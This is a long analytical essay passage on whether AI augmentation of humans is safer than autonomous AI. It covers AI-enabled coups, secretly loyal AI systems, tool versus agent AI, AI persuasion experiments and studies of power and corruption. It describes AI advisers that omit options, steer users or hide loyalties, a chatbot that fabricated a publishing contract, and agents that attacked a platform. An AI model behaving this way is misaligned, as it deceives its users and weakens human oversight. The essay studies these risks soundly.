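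Benson-Tilsen applies this to people. Extra intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas, as it does in speculative AI research. It may do less to speed up regulation, which depends on convincing the public and politicians. Regulators can find a giant data centre by its demand for energy and chips, but speculative research needs only ordinary computers and conversation. If researchers get far enough ahead, they may escape regulation altogether, as tax evaders and media pirates sometimes do.

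Alignment research also needs difficult ideas, so it ought to benefit. Benson-Tilsen's list includes reasons it might benefit less. Work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many fairly clever people, and one advance leads more readily to the next. Alignment may depend more on abilities that IQ tests don't capture well.

The list includes an answer to his own reversal test, which is that a fast change could weaken restraints that society has built around people's present abilities. But this argument has much less force against a gradual increase in those abilities that gives institutions time to adjust.

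In almost all these scenarios, the disaster is that enhanced people build a misaligned AI. The scenarios are therefore a poor argument for the strong claim, because the main threat in them is autonomous AI, and enhanced humans are dangerous mainly because they bring it closer. Dai takes a similar view of aligned AI. He thinks it could push progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI and still be better than having only unaligned AI.

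The weak claim is more convincing. A commenter on the essay, who assumed his own IQ was 145, observed that millions of people are more intelligent than he is, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. He concluded that good judgement about humanity's largest problems has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that such judgement also requires other traits, which nobody has properly identified. He thinks that people with those traits would still achieve more with a higher IQ, but that people without them would need a lot of extra intelligence to compensate. If he is right, the benefit of enhancement depends heavily on how many people have traits that nobody can yet measure or select for.

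## The objection that augmentation gives power to a few

Nobody can reliably select leaders for good judgement, but even a bad leader needs other people's help. A firm that wants to hide a poisonous product, for example, needs its chemists and accountants to keep quiet, and any of them can refuse, stall, resign or tell a newspaper. Defenders of augmentation give this dependence on others as one reason to trust humans with more ability.

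AI could remove this protection by learning to do their work. The leader would then no longer need their consent, and their power would pass to whoever directs the AI. This could happen without anyone planning a tyranny, and the AI would only have to follow instructions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, give examples of how refusal limits what powerful people can do. Soldiers often decline to join coups, whistleblowers make corporate crime riskier, and even autocrats have to keep the army on their side. Another example is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The two refusals did Nixon a lot of political damage,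 but they didn't save the prosecutor's job, because Nixon needed only one official willing to dismiss him.

### Three routes to a coup

Writing in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than any that existed then, which would surpass the best human experts in fields like weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They estimate that if such systems used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, a leading company could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They describe three ways a leader could seize power, but make no claim about how many leaders would want to.

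A head of state is often commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey him. If developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order in a crisis that soldiers would have refused. AI systems loyal to one leader could also do harm in the civil service. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and with cheap AI labour a president could enforce every minor rule against his opponents.

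*Hidden loyalties.* The head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some ran the army's robots. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed, but it becomes easier once AI has replaced them. Outsiders might still find the loyalty if they had enough access. Davidson and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched an AI model for a hidden objective. The teams with access to its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

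A few people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful AI, on grounds of secrecy or safety. They could use it to plan a political campaign, find loopholes in the constitution, hack the army's robots, or design weapons and have automated factories build them in secret. Building weapons in secret would work even if the army had no robots to hack.

These routes also reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether those systems would go along with a coup. A secretly loyal AI could do its best work for its master and give everyone else slightly worse advice.

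Machines could refuse orders too, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to refuse illegal ones. They also propose preventing any single person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, for example by requiring several senior officials to approve an order. But an AI often knows less about the situation than a soldier on the spot, and is easier to deceive. A leader with a better AI could also use it to search for a legal argument that the robots would accept but an experienced officer would reject. An argument that persuades one robot will probably persuade every copy of it, whereas soldiers would each judge it for themselves.

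### When obedience is the problem

Davidson and colleagues think a coup is possible whether or not the AI is aligned. If it only seemed aligned, a coup might succeed until the AI took power from the people it had helped. The philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that successful intent alignment would itself create a catastrophic risk. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. Because an intent-aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, they gain nearly all of its power.

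He expects this to end badly in one of several ways. The operators might use the AGI as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal. One of them might become a dictator, using surveillance against rivals at home and military superiority against those abroad. Or a dictator might hand so many decisions to the AGI that it ends up in control after all.

Friederich uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise while the world is changing, and state risks, which last as long as a situation does. Misaligned AGI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger mostly goes away once engineers learn to align it, whereas obedient AGI is mainly a state risk, because somebody could misuse it as long as it exists.

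Even a small yearly risk adds up if it persists. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that someone used AGI to seize lasting control, the total would reach about 20 per cent after 22 years and 63 per cent after a century. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, the total would never reach 10 per cent. Friederich thinks catastrophic misuse is almost certain in time, because operators change and power may corrupt them. That conclusion depends on institutions failing to reduce the yearly risk quickly.

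He doubts they could do so by law alone. A democracy might allow only elected leaders to use the most powerful systems, and only for approved purposes. But the AGI would help a leader break those rules, just as an army would if it put its commander's wishes above the constitution.

Friederich's tentative alternative is AGI that isn't intent-aligned with anyone. It would respect human rights and serve human welfare, but also have some goals of its own and resist any individual who tried to take it over. He compares it to a university protected by academic freedom and to a constitutional court. His proposal has the same drawback as Wei Dai's proposal for an AI that serves idealised humans, since a system designed to resist would-be tyrants may also resist people trying to correct its mistakes.

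It is also very different from augmentation, because it takes the final say away from the operator. Friederich's argument is therefore a serious challenge to people who want powerful AI to do as its user asks. He leaves open whether misaligned AI is the greater of the two risks.

### A warning from inside a laboratory

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also worries that rulers will no longer need people who can refuse their orders. Today's autocracies depend on people to carry out orders, he writes, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. He fears that autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy would remove those limits. Because these tools need so few operators, they could also help a democratic government get round the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on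 its own citizens. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits it is awkward for him to include the companies, but they have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda.

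He has an obvious interest in ranking companies below governments, but he argues that a company lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what it would need to do to become an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious. Davidson and colleagues describe how a company could get around this by using the state's own army, if the company's systems had hidden loyalties. They name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

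Amodei still wants democracies to have enough AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and gives this as Anthropic's reason for supplying American intelligence and defence agencies. He accepts that this could backfire, and compares such democracies to an immune system that may attack the body.

### Augmented leaders and augmented workers

A general who commands ten thousand obedient drones is augmented by the usual definition, because he has become much more capable and still chooses the goals. But the drones fully automate the jobs of the soldiers he no longer needs. Critics who worry about concentrated power are usually thinking of the general, while many defenders of augmentation are thinking of better-equipped soldiers.

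The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) makes the defenders' case in *The Turing Trap*. When a machine helps people do things they could never do before, employers still need those people, who can insist on a share of the money and a voice in decisions. They lose that bargaining power if the machine copies what they already do. An automated economy could still support them generously, but they would be in a weak position to object if its owners changed their minds.

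Part of his argument is that no single person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business, so the business has to spread its decisions among many people, and nobody can buy their knowledge. Once that knowledge is in a machine, one owner can have all of it. Amodei similarly writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy needing the whole population.

Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. He uses them to show that American tax law favours automation, since the company without employees generates much less tax. The owner of that company could also commit a crime more easily. If he wanted to spy on customers for a politician, he would have no employees to hide it from, while the other owner might have to hide it from a thousand.

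This reply shows that augmentation need not concentrate power, but it is weaker as a prediction about governments. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines made pilots far more productive and that airlines then employed more of them, because so many more people wanted to fly. A ruler who wants to arrest 500 opponents has no similar reason to keep hiring. If AI makes each police officer ten times as productive, the ruler could make those arrests with a tenth of the officers, even though the AI augments officers rather than replacing them with robots.

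Brynjolfsson doesn't expect markets to choose augmentation on their own. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible, managers like to cut labour costs, and lawmakers tax wages more heavily than investment. (In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.) He proposes fairer taxes and more training, which could sway an employer who automates to save money but would do little to sway a ruler who automates to get obedience and might gladly pay extra for it. Brynjolfsson also concedes that it can be hard in practice to tell whether a technology replaces people or complements them.

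People may also keep their jobs but lose their independence. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most of an army's personnel consult the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks the adviser, which then tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The army is still made up of humans who could refuse, but hardly any do.

The objection therefore supports the weak claim more than the strong one. Augmentation can concentrate power, especially when it lets a leader need fewer people. But a fully autonomous workforce that obeys one person concentrates power even more, so anyone who raises their estimate of the risk that someone seizes power under augmentation should usually raise it under autonomous AI too.

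### From a thousand people to five

Suppose a governor wants to carry out an illegal mass eviction. The job used to take 1,000 people. With AI assistants it takes 100, and later only 5 people supervising autonomous systems. The governor has a staff of 2,000, of whom 100 would willingly take part.

Only 100 people are willing to help him, so he can't do the job when it takes 1,000. When it takes 100, he can just manage if he finds them all, and when it takes 5, he has twenty times as many volunteers as he needs. If labour were the only obstacle, refusal would stop being a check once the job took 100 people, long before the work was fully automated.

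He also has to keep the plan secret. Suppose each person he approaches has a 2 per cent chance of alerting a judge in time, whether from conscience or carelessness. If he approaches *n* people and they act independently, the chance that nobody alerts a judge is 0.98 to the power *n*.

| People needed | Chance of secrecy if he knows who is willing | Chance of secrecy if he has to ask at random |
|---|---|---|
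| 1,000 | Too few willing people | Too few willing people |
| 100 | 13% | Practically none |
| 5 | 90% | About 13%, if he asks 100 people |

If a governor knows who is willing, he has about an even chance of keeping the secret with 34 people. If he doesn't, he will have to ask about 100 people to find 5, and his chances are as poor as if he needed 100 people he already knew were willing. Surveillance could therefore weaken refusal as a check on him even if the job still took as many people. Amodei fears that a powerful AI could read everyone's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a governor could use the same list to decide whom not to ask.

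Real people don't act independently. One officer's public refusal may encourage fifty others to refuse, while a rumour that everyone else has agreed may silence them. With only five people, a refusal is less likely to spread, but each person matters more. Any one of five experts can stop the governor if he needs those particular five, but if he can replace them from a hundred willing people, he can keep asking until someone agrees, as Nixon did.

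### How many people a government still needs

Small groups seized power long before AI. Davidson and colleagues mention coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. These groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them, whether out of fear, confusion, sympathy or reluctance to shed blood.

But ten soldiers can't collect taxes, guard prisons and police a country after a coup. A new ruler has always needed thousands of people to do that, and some of them could later turn against him. AI could change this stage the most, because a ruler could use it to replace even the allies who helped him take power.

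The danger would be growing if coercive and administrative work needed fewer people. Useful figures would include the number of staff needed to guard a thousand prisoners, watch a city or operate a hundred armed drones, and the number of officials who must approve an order before the machines act. Staff numbers can also fall for harmless reasons, as when simpler tax rules let a tax office employ fewer clerks. Strikes would provide more direct evidence. If prison guards or tax officials walk out and the government can carry on without them for months, those workers have lost most of their power to refuse, however many are still employed.

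## The objection that the AI still does the thinking, so alignment is still needed

Suppose a governor who doesn't want to evict anyone asks an AI how to protect a riverside town from floods. The AI offers her three designs for a concrete wall, all with correct figures. It leaves out the cheaper plan of restoring the marshes upstream, because its training happened to favour big construction projects. The governor compares the walls carefully, picks the best one and signs the order. Her officials could refuse to build the wall, but they have no reason to.

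The governor means well and keeps the decision, and the AI only gives advice, yet its fault still reaches the town. Critics of augmentation generalise from cases like this:

1. People consult an adviser far abler than themselves because they can't find the best plans alone, and often can't fully judge them either.
2. What they do therefore depends on which plans the adviser proposes, which it omits and what it emphasises.
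3. The adviser selects and describes plans by some standard that it got from its training.
4. If that standard differs from what the user wants, the user's actions will drift towards it.

If this is right, an AI adviser needs alignment just as an agent does. A comment in *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* goes further, arguing that once an AI plans better than humans, it hardly matters whether anyone also gives it the means to act. The reason given is that useful answers are the ones that let people steer the future towards a narrow target.

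This objection shows that a misaligned AI adviser is dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as a misaligned agent of the same ability. An adviser has to get a person to accept each step, and the person may refuse one that looks strange, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed nobody's consent.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky made the best-known proposal for a powerful AI that only advises. The post explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

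Karnofsky split such programs into two steps. The program first calculates which action A would do best on some measure P, given a set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and other good options, while an agent carries out A. A tool isn't instructed to bring about a high P in the world. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He thought building a tool was much safer than trying to give an agent the right goal. He put the chance of disaster with an agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was safe.

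Yudkowsky replied the same year that much of the difficulty is in producing the summary. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. The AI has to choose a few things to tell the user from a vast number of possibilities, and its designers have to specify what makes an explanation good.

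He used a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A sick man asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself. This outcome literally meets his request, because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This could happen only if the AI's score depends on how the report affects the person reading it. Karnofsky's tool scores actions first and reports them afterwards, so it would avoid this particular failure. Today's assistants are closer to Yudkowsky's case, because companies train them partly on how users rate their answers.

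A user who reviews an AI's plans may still fail to reject a bad one if its description hides the harm. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering proposes either killing everyone or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. Anyone can choose correctly between those because the first plan is described honestly. But Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) relays a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to humans, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

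### Four plans out of a million

Suppose an AI searches 2^20 (1,048,576) plans and shows its user the 4 it ranks highest. Cutting the list to 4 takes 18 halvings, and the user's choice of one plan from those 4 takes 2 more, so the AI has done 90 per cent of the halvings. Doubling the number of plans shown gives the user only one more halving, so she would have to read 1,024 plans to do half the halvings herself.

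Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a count of this kind. It ranks all possible outcomes by someone's preferences and measures what fraction are at least as good as the one achieved. Hitting the best outcome in 1,048,576 counts as 20 halvings, or 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several such measures, and its general set-up includes a default, meaning what to expect if nobody acts. A contributor to *How to measure optimisation power* finds Yudkowsky's version of little practical use, which is fair. Nobody has a complete list of possible flood defences, so the 90 per cent figure is only an illustration.

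Even with a complete list, the count would measure who did the narrowing, not whose preferences the final choice satisfied. Suppose 1,000 of the million plans would enrich the AI's maker. Four plans drawn at random would include one of these about 0.4 per cent of the time. An AI biased towards its maker could fill all four places with them, and the user would end up with one however carefully she chose. An AI that used the user's own ranking of the plans would also do 18 halvings, but it would serve her perfectly.

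The count also leaves out her choice of goal. If she can give any of 1,024 instructions, and each produces a different set of 4 plans, then her instruction and final choice together pick one plan out of 4,096, or 2^12. This credits her with 12 halvings and the AI with only 8, but it assumes that the AI follows her instruction faithfully, which is the point in dispute.

A veto adds little to the count of halvings. If she can also reject all four plans, she has a fifth option, and her share rises only from 2 halvings to about 2.3, though stopping a disastrous plan may matter more than everything else she does. Choosing among four nearly identical walls counts as 2 halvings, even though the choice makes almost no difference.

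Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, raises the further difficulty that an AI can help form the goal itself. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, invented a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. He then took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the company's office in Hangzhou and asked for an explanation.

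The guard chose to go to the meeting, but the chatbot had supplied his reason for going. Ji argues that when an AI ranks careers or strategies, people can still appear to choose for themselves even though the ranking has already determined which futures look realistic to them. If so, a user whose goals came partly from an AI adviser doesn't deserve full credit for choosing them.

### What an AI can talk people into

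*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much an AI can influence people by text alone, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on one of 10 British policy questions from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

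The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers also gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written, and tested an AI slowed to a debater's pace.

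| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how many claims it made. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were wrong.

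In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

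An adviser's influence may not need to last that long, since a governor only has to stay convinced until she signs. She may also consult her AI every day and trust it because its earlier advice was good, whereas the participants had no such history with the AI they talked to. But she has more at stake than they did, and a staff who can argue with her. The experiments also tested an AI that was instructed to persuade. They are strong evidence that an adviser could sway its user if it tried, but whether an ordinary adviser would try depends on its alignment. They also tested persuasion by giving many arguments, rather than by omitting facts, such as leaving out the marshes.

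### What the user still has to trust

Defenders of augmentation can answer that checking a plan is often easier than producing it. Researchers took about 30 years, and needed a cluster of computers at the end, to show that a Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer. But anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube and seeing whether each face is a single colour, so the AI that supplies the solution doesn't need good intentions.

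But turning the cube doesn't show whether a shorter solution exists. If a plan is easy to test, the user doesn't have to trust the AI about whether the plan works. She still has to trust the AI about the plans it didn't show her and about side effects that the test doesn't cover. The governor could hire an engineer to confirm that the wall will hold, and still never hear about the marshes. Some plans, such as a change to the pension system, can't be fully tested without carrying them out. We also need experiments to find out how often human reviewers catch errors in practice.

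A narrow tool, such as a program that only finds routes or predicts how proteins fold, needs no aims of its own, and Karnofsky's argument still works well for it. The user doesn't have to worry about hidden goals or deliberate deception, but she still depends on the designers having chosen the right measure. For example, Gwern notes that route planners that send each driver the quickest way can make traffic worse for everyone.

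This reply gets weaker as tools become more general. Gwern also worries that a very capable tool might contain a planner that pursues dangerous intermediate goals. He thought this risk was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. Someone who uses only a dozen narrow tools avoids much of this risk and does more of the thinking herself because she has to combine their results, but she will be slower than a rival who asks a general assistant for the finished plan.

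A user can also compare the advice of several AIs. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a serious flaw in a plan. If their faults are independent, all three will hide it only 0.1 per cent of the time. But AIs can go wrong together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If half of that 10 per cent comes from a fault they share, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, all of them will hide the flaw at least 5 per cent of the time, however many the user asks.

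A user who compares several AIs' answers does not need to trust any particular AI. But at least one of them must still be sound, and she must recognise the sound one when the AIs disagree. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that making more claims is more persuasive, she may side with whichever AI makes the most.

Researchers could measure how much these safeguards help by giving people a planning problem, such as placing ambulances in a simulated city, for which the researchers already know the best answers. Some people would work alone and others would have an honest AI adviser. A third group would have the same AI, secretly instructed to steer them towards a poor plan without lying. In the two groups with advisers, some people could test plans in a simulator and others could consult a second AI from another company. A separate group would have only narrow tools, some with a slightly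 wrong measure built in.

If people with the steered adviser and the simulator did nearly as well as people with the honest adviser, checking would have replaced most of the need for alignment on that task. If they did worse than people working alone, the adviser would have done net harm despite the checking. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with stronger AIs and people of the same ability as before. Critics should predict that a more capable steered adviser does more harm and that the safeguards catch less of it. If the harm didn't grow, their argument would be much weaker. A secret instruction is only a rough substitute for an unintended fault, which might be easier or harder to spot.

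### The pressure to remove the person

All these safeguards take a person's time, and a competitor can save that time by doing without them. Gwern bases this argument on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human check accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed of those decisions.

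The pressure to drop the human check also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 9 hours to draft a plan and a person takes 1 hour to check it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If a better AI drafts the plan in 1 hour and the check still takes an hour, dropping the check makes the work twice as fast. If the AI needs only 6 minutes, dropping the check makes the work eleven times as fast.

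Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and people ended up mainly preparing openings.

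Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a person adds little once the program plays better. Flood defence is different because people disagree about how much a marsh or a view of the river is worth. The chess example applies better to trading and air combat, where speed matters a great deal and the score is fairly clear.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, since an AI learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always refrain from acting. However, a company could let an AI choose its own training examples without letting it run anything in the outside world. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool will often recommend its own use as an agent, because the best plan for reaching a goal uses all the owner's resources well, and the AI may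 be the most powerful of them.

Karnofsky came to partly agree with this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he says that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and reward, may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also came to think that modern methods make an AI's reasoning extremely hard to inspect. He still saw some potential in tools but thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible.

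Karnofsky's 2012 answer to the argument from competition is more convincing. A programmer who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution, and is unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals. Karnofsky concluded that the remedy is to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Competition is a reason to doubt that augmentation will last without such restrictions, but it is not evidence that augmentation is unsafe while it lasts.

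### A faster connection to the same AI

Brain interfaces speed up communication, but much of the delay a human adds comes from thinking. If a person spends 12 minutes of an hour's checking on reading the screen and typing, a perfect interface would still leave 48 minutes.

Connecting a person to an unaligned AI also doesn't align the AI. In the selection example, even if the AI sent its four plans straight into the user's brain, it would still have done 18 of the 20 halvings. If the suggestions felt like her own thoughts, which is speculative, she might question them less than if she read them on a screen.

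A less speculative case is a speech implant that uses AI to guess a paralysed person's sentences from noisy brain signals. If the AI regularly made the person sound more agreeable than they meant to be, they would have little time to correct it during a conversation.

Brain signals might help with alignment by revealing doubts that the user hasn't put into words. A well-aligned adviser could respond by slowing down or offering other plans, but a badly aligned one could use the same signals to find out which of its arguments were working.

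## Does power make people behave worse?

The objections about unsafe people and concentrated power both depend on how people behave when they gain power. If power makes decent people dishonest or cruel, then giving an ordinary person a thousand AI assistants creates a new danger. If it only lets bad people do more harm, choosing carefully who gets the assistants would remove much of the danger.

The usual authority on this is the historian Lord Acton, who wrote in an April 1887 letter that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He was writing to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the papacy he had reviewed harshly. Acton thought Creighton was too ready to excuse popes and kings for things that would disgrace anyone else. He argued that if historians presume anything about powerful people, they should presume the worst, and more so the more power those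 people had. His remark was therefore mainly about the burden of proof when judging historical figures, not a finding about what power does to a person's character.

### Three claims in one saying

People who quote Acton may mean that power changes people, that it reveals what they already were, or that bad people seek it. Suppose a third of a city's police chiefs take bribes, but only a tenth of its constables do. The job may have made the chiefs greedy. They may always have been willing to take a bribe, but nobody offered them one worth taking until they were promoted. Or the greediest constables may have worked hardest for promotion.

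If the city chose its chiefs by lot and they still took more bribes than constables, the reason couldn't be that greedy people seek the job. But random assignment doesn't fully separate power changing people from power revealing what they were already like, because chiefs chosen by lot would also be offered bigger bribes. To separate the two, researchers need to measure people's honesty before they get power, and preferably again after they lose it. A chief whom power had changed might keep cheating on his taxes after he retired. To find out whether bad people seek power, researchers can compare those who apply for it with those who don't, before anyone has been chosen.

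### Managers with a pay packet

The classic experiment is David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated job. Half had powers such as raising or cutting pay, and the others could only persuade. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), the students with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 16 per cent of them. These students also rated their workers lower and were less likely to credit them with any motivation of their own. When asked about meeting a worker for coffee, 35 per cent of them wanted to, compared with 79 per cent of the other students.

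Using a power that comes with the job is hardly corruption, and a manager who has just given someone a raise may reasonably think that the raise explains the extra effort. The lower ratings and the coffee result suggest corruption more strongly. But if the two groups were equal in size, the coffee result compares only about 5 students in one group with 11 in the other.

MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked specialists in the field, but found none. His own pilot study had only seven participants. He reports that those with powers used them in just one of 12 attempts, but this counts only threats of punishment, and all four participants who could offer a raise did so. The contrast with Kipnis is therefore less sharp than it first appears, and the pilot neither confirms Kipnis's result nor casts much doubt on it.

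(The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is better known but less useful. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards.)

### Fewer brakes

In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) propose the most influential theory in this field. They argue that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people notice what they could gain and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and punishment, so they hold back. On this theory, power can lead to good or bad behavior, because someone with fewer inhibitions may harass a colleague but may also jump into a river to save a stranger while others hesitate.

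*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 results from 154 papers and found mixed support for the theory that power reduces inhibition. Holding power made people feel powerful, and feeling powerful was associated with less inhibition. But holding power also directly increased inhibition, perhaps because a position of power brings responsibilities. Feeling powerful explained behaviour better than holding power did.

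If power mainly removes restraint, its effect should depend on what was being restrained. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, roughly how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. Feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behaviour only in people with a weak moral identity. Lamprinakos, Stavraki and colleagues (2024) similarly found that power can increase or decrease cheating, because it makes people more confident in whatever they were already thinking.

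These results favour the view that power reveals people's existing character. They also suggest a risk with AI assistants. When an assistant's abilities have already made a user surer of himself, the assistant may also tell him he is right. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

### Leaders who could help themselves

Many experiments on power ask people to remember or imagine having it. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) warns that participants may then guess what the researcher expects and behave accordingly. Antonakis and his colleagues avoided this by giving people real control over other people's money.

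*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much the leader and the followers, who were in the same room, would be paid. The leader could accept the default split, give up a little to make it more equal, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which was to take 150 extra points and reduce the followers' total by 180.

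| Chance that a leader took extra at the followers' expense | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

More followers and more options each raised the chance by about 20 percentage points, but they also changed what the leader was deciding. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost only 20 each, which may have seemed less unkind. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain. A person who won't steal £50 but will steal £150 hasn't necessarily changed, since he may always have been willing to steal £100 or more.

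In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and told them the result. Only about 3 per cent endorsed taking extra at the followers' expense. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five, and earned about $59 on average. They all began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the more profitable fourth option in the third.

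Some leaders broke the rule they had just endorsed even when their power didn't grow. Of those who had said a responsible leader wouldn't take extra, 47 per cent kept to this throughout the last two stages if their power stayed the same, but only 19 per cent did if it grew.

The timing suggests that temptation explains much of why leaders with growing power took extra more often. The estimated probability that such a leader would take extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when the new followers arrived, which could easily be chance. It rose to 39 per cent when the more profitable option appeared. For the other leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent.

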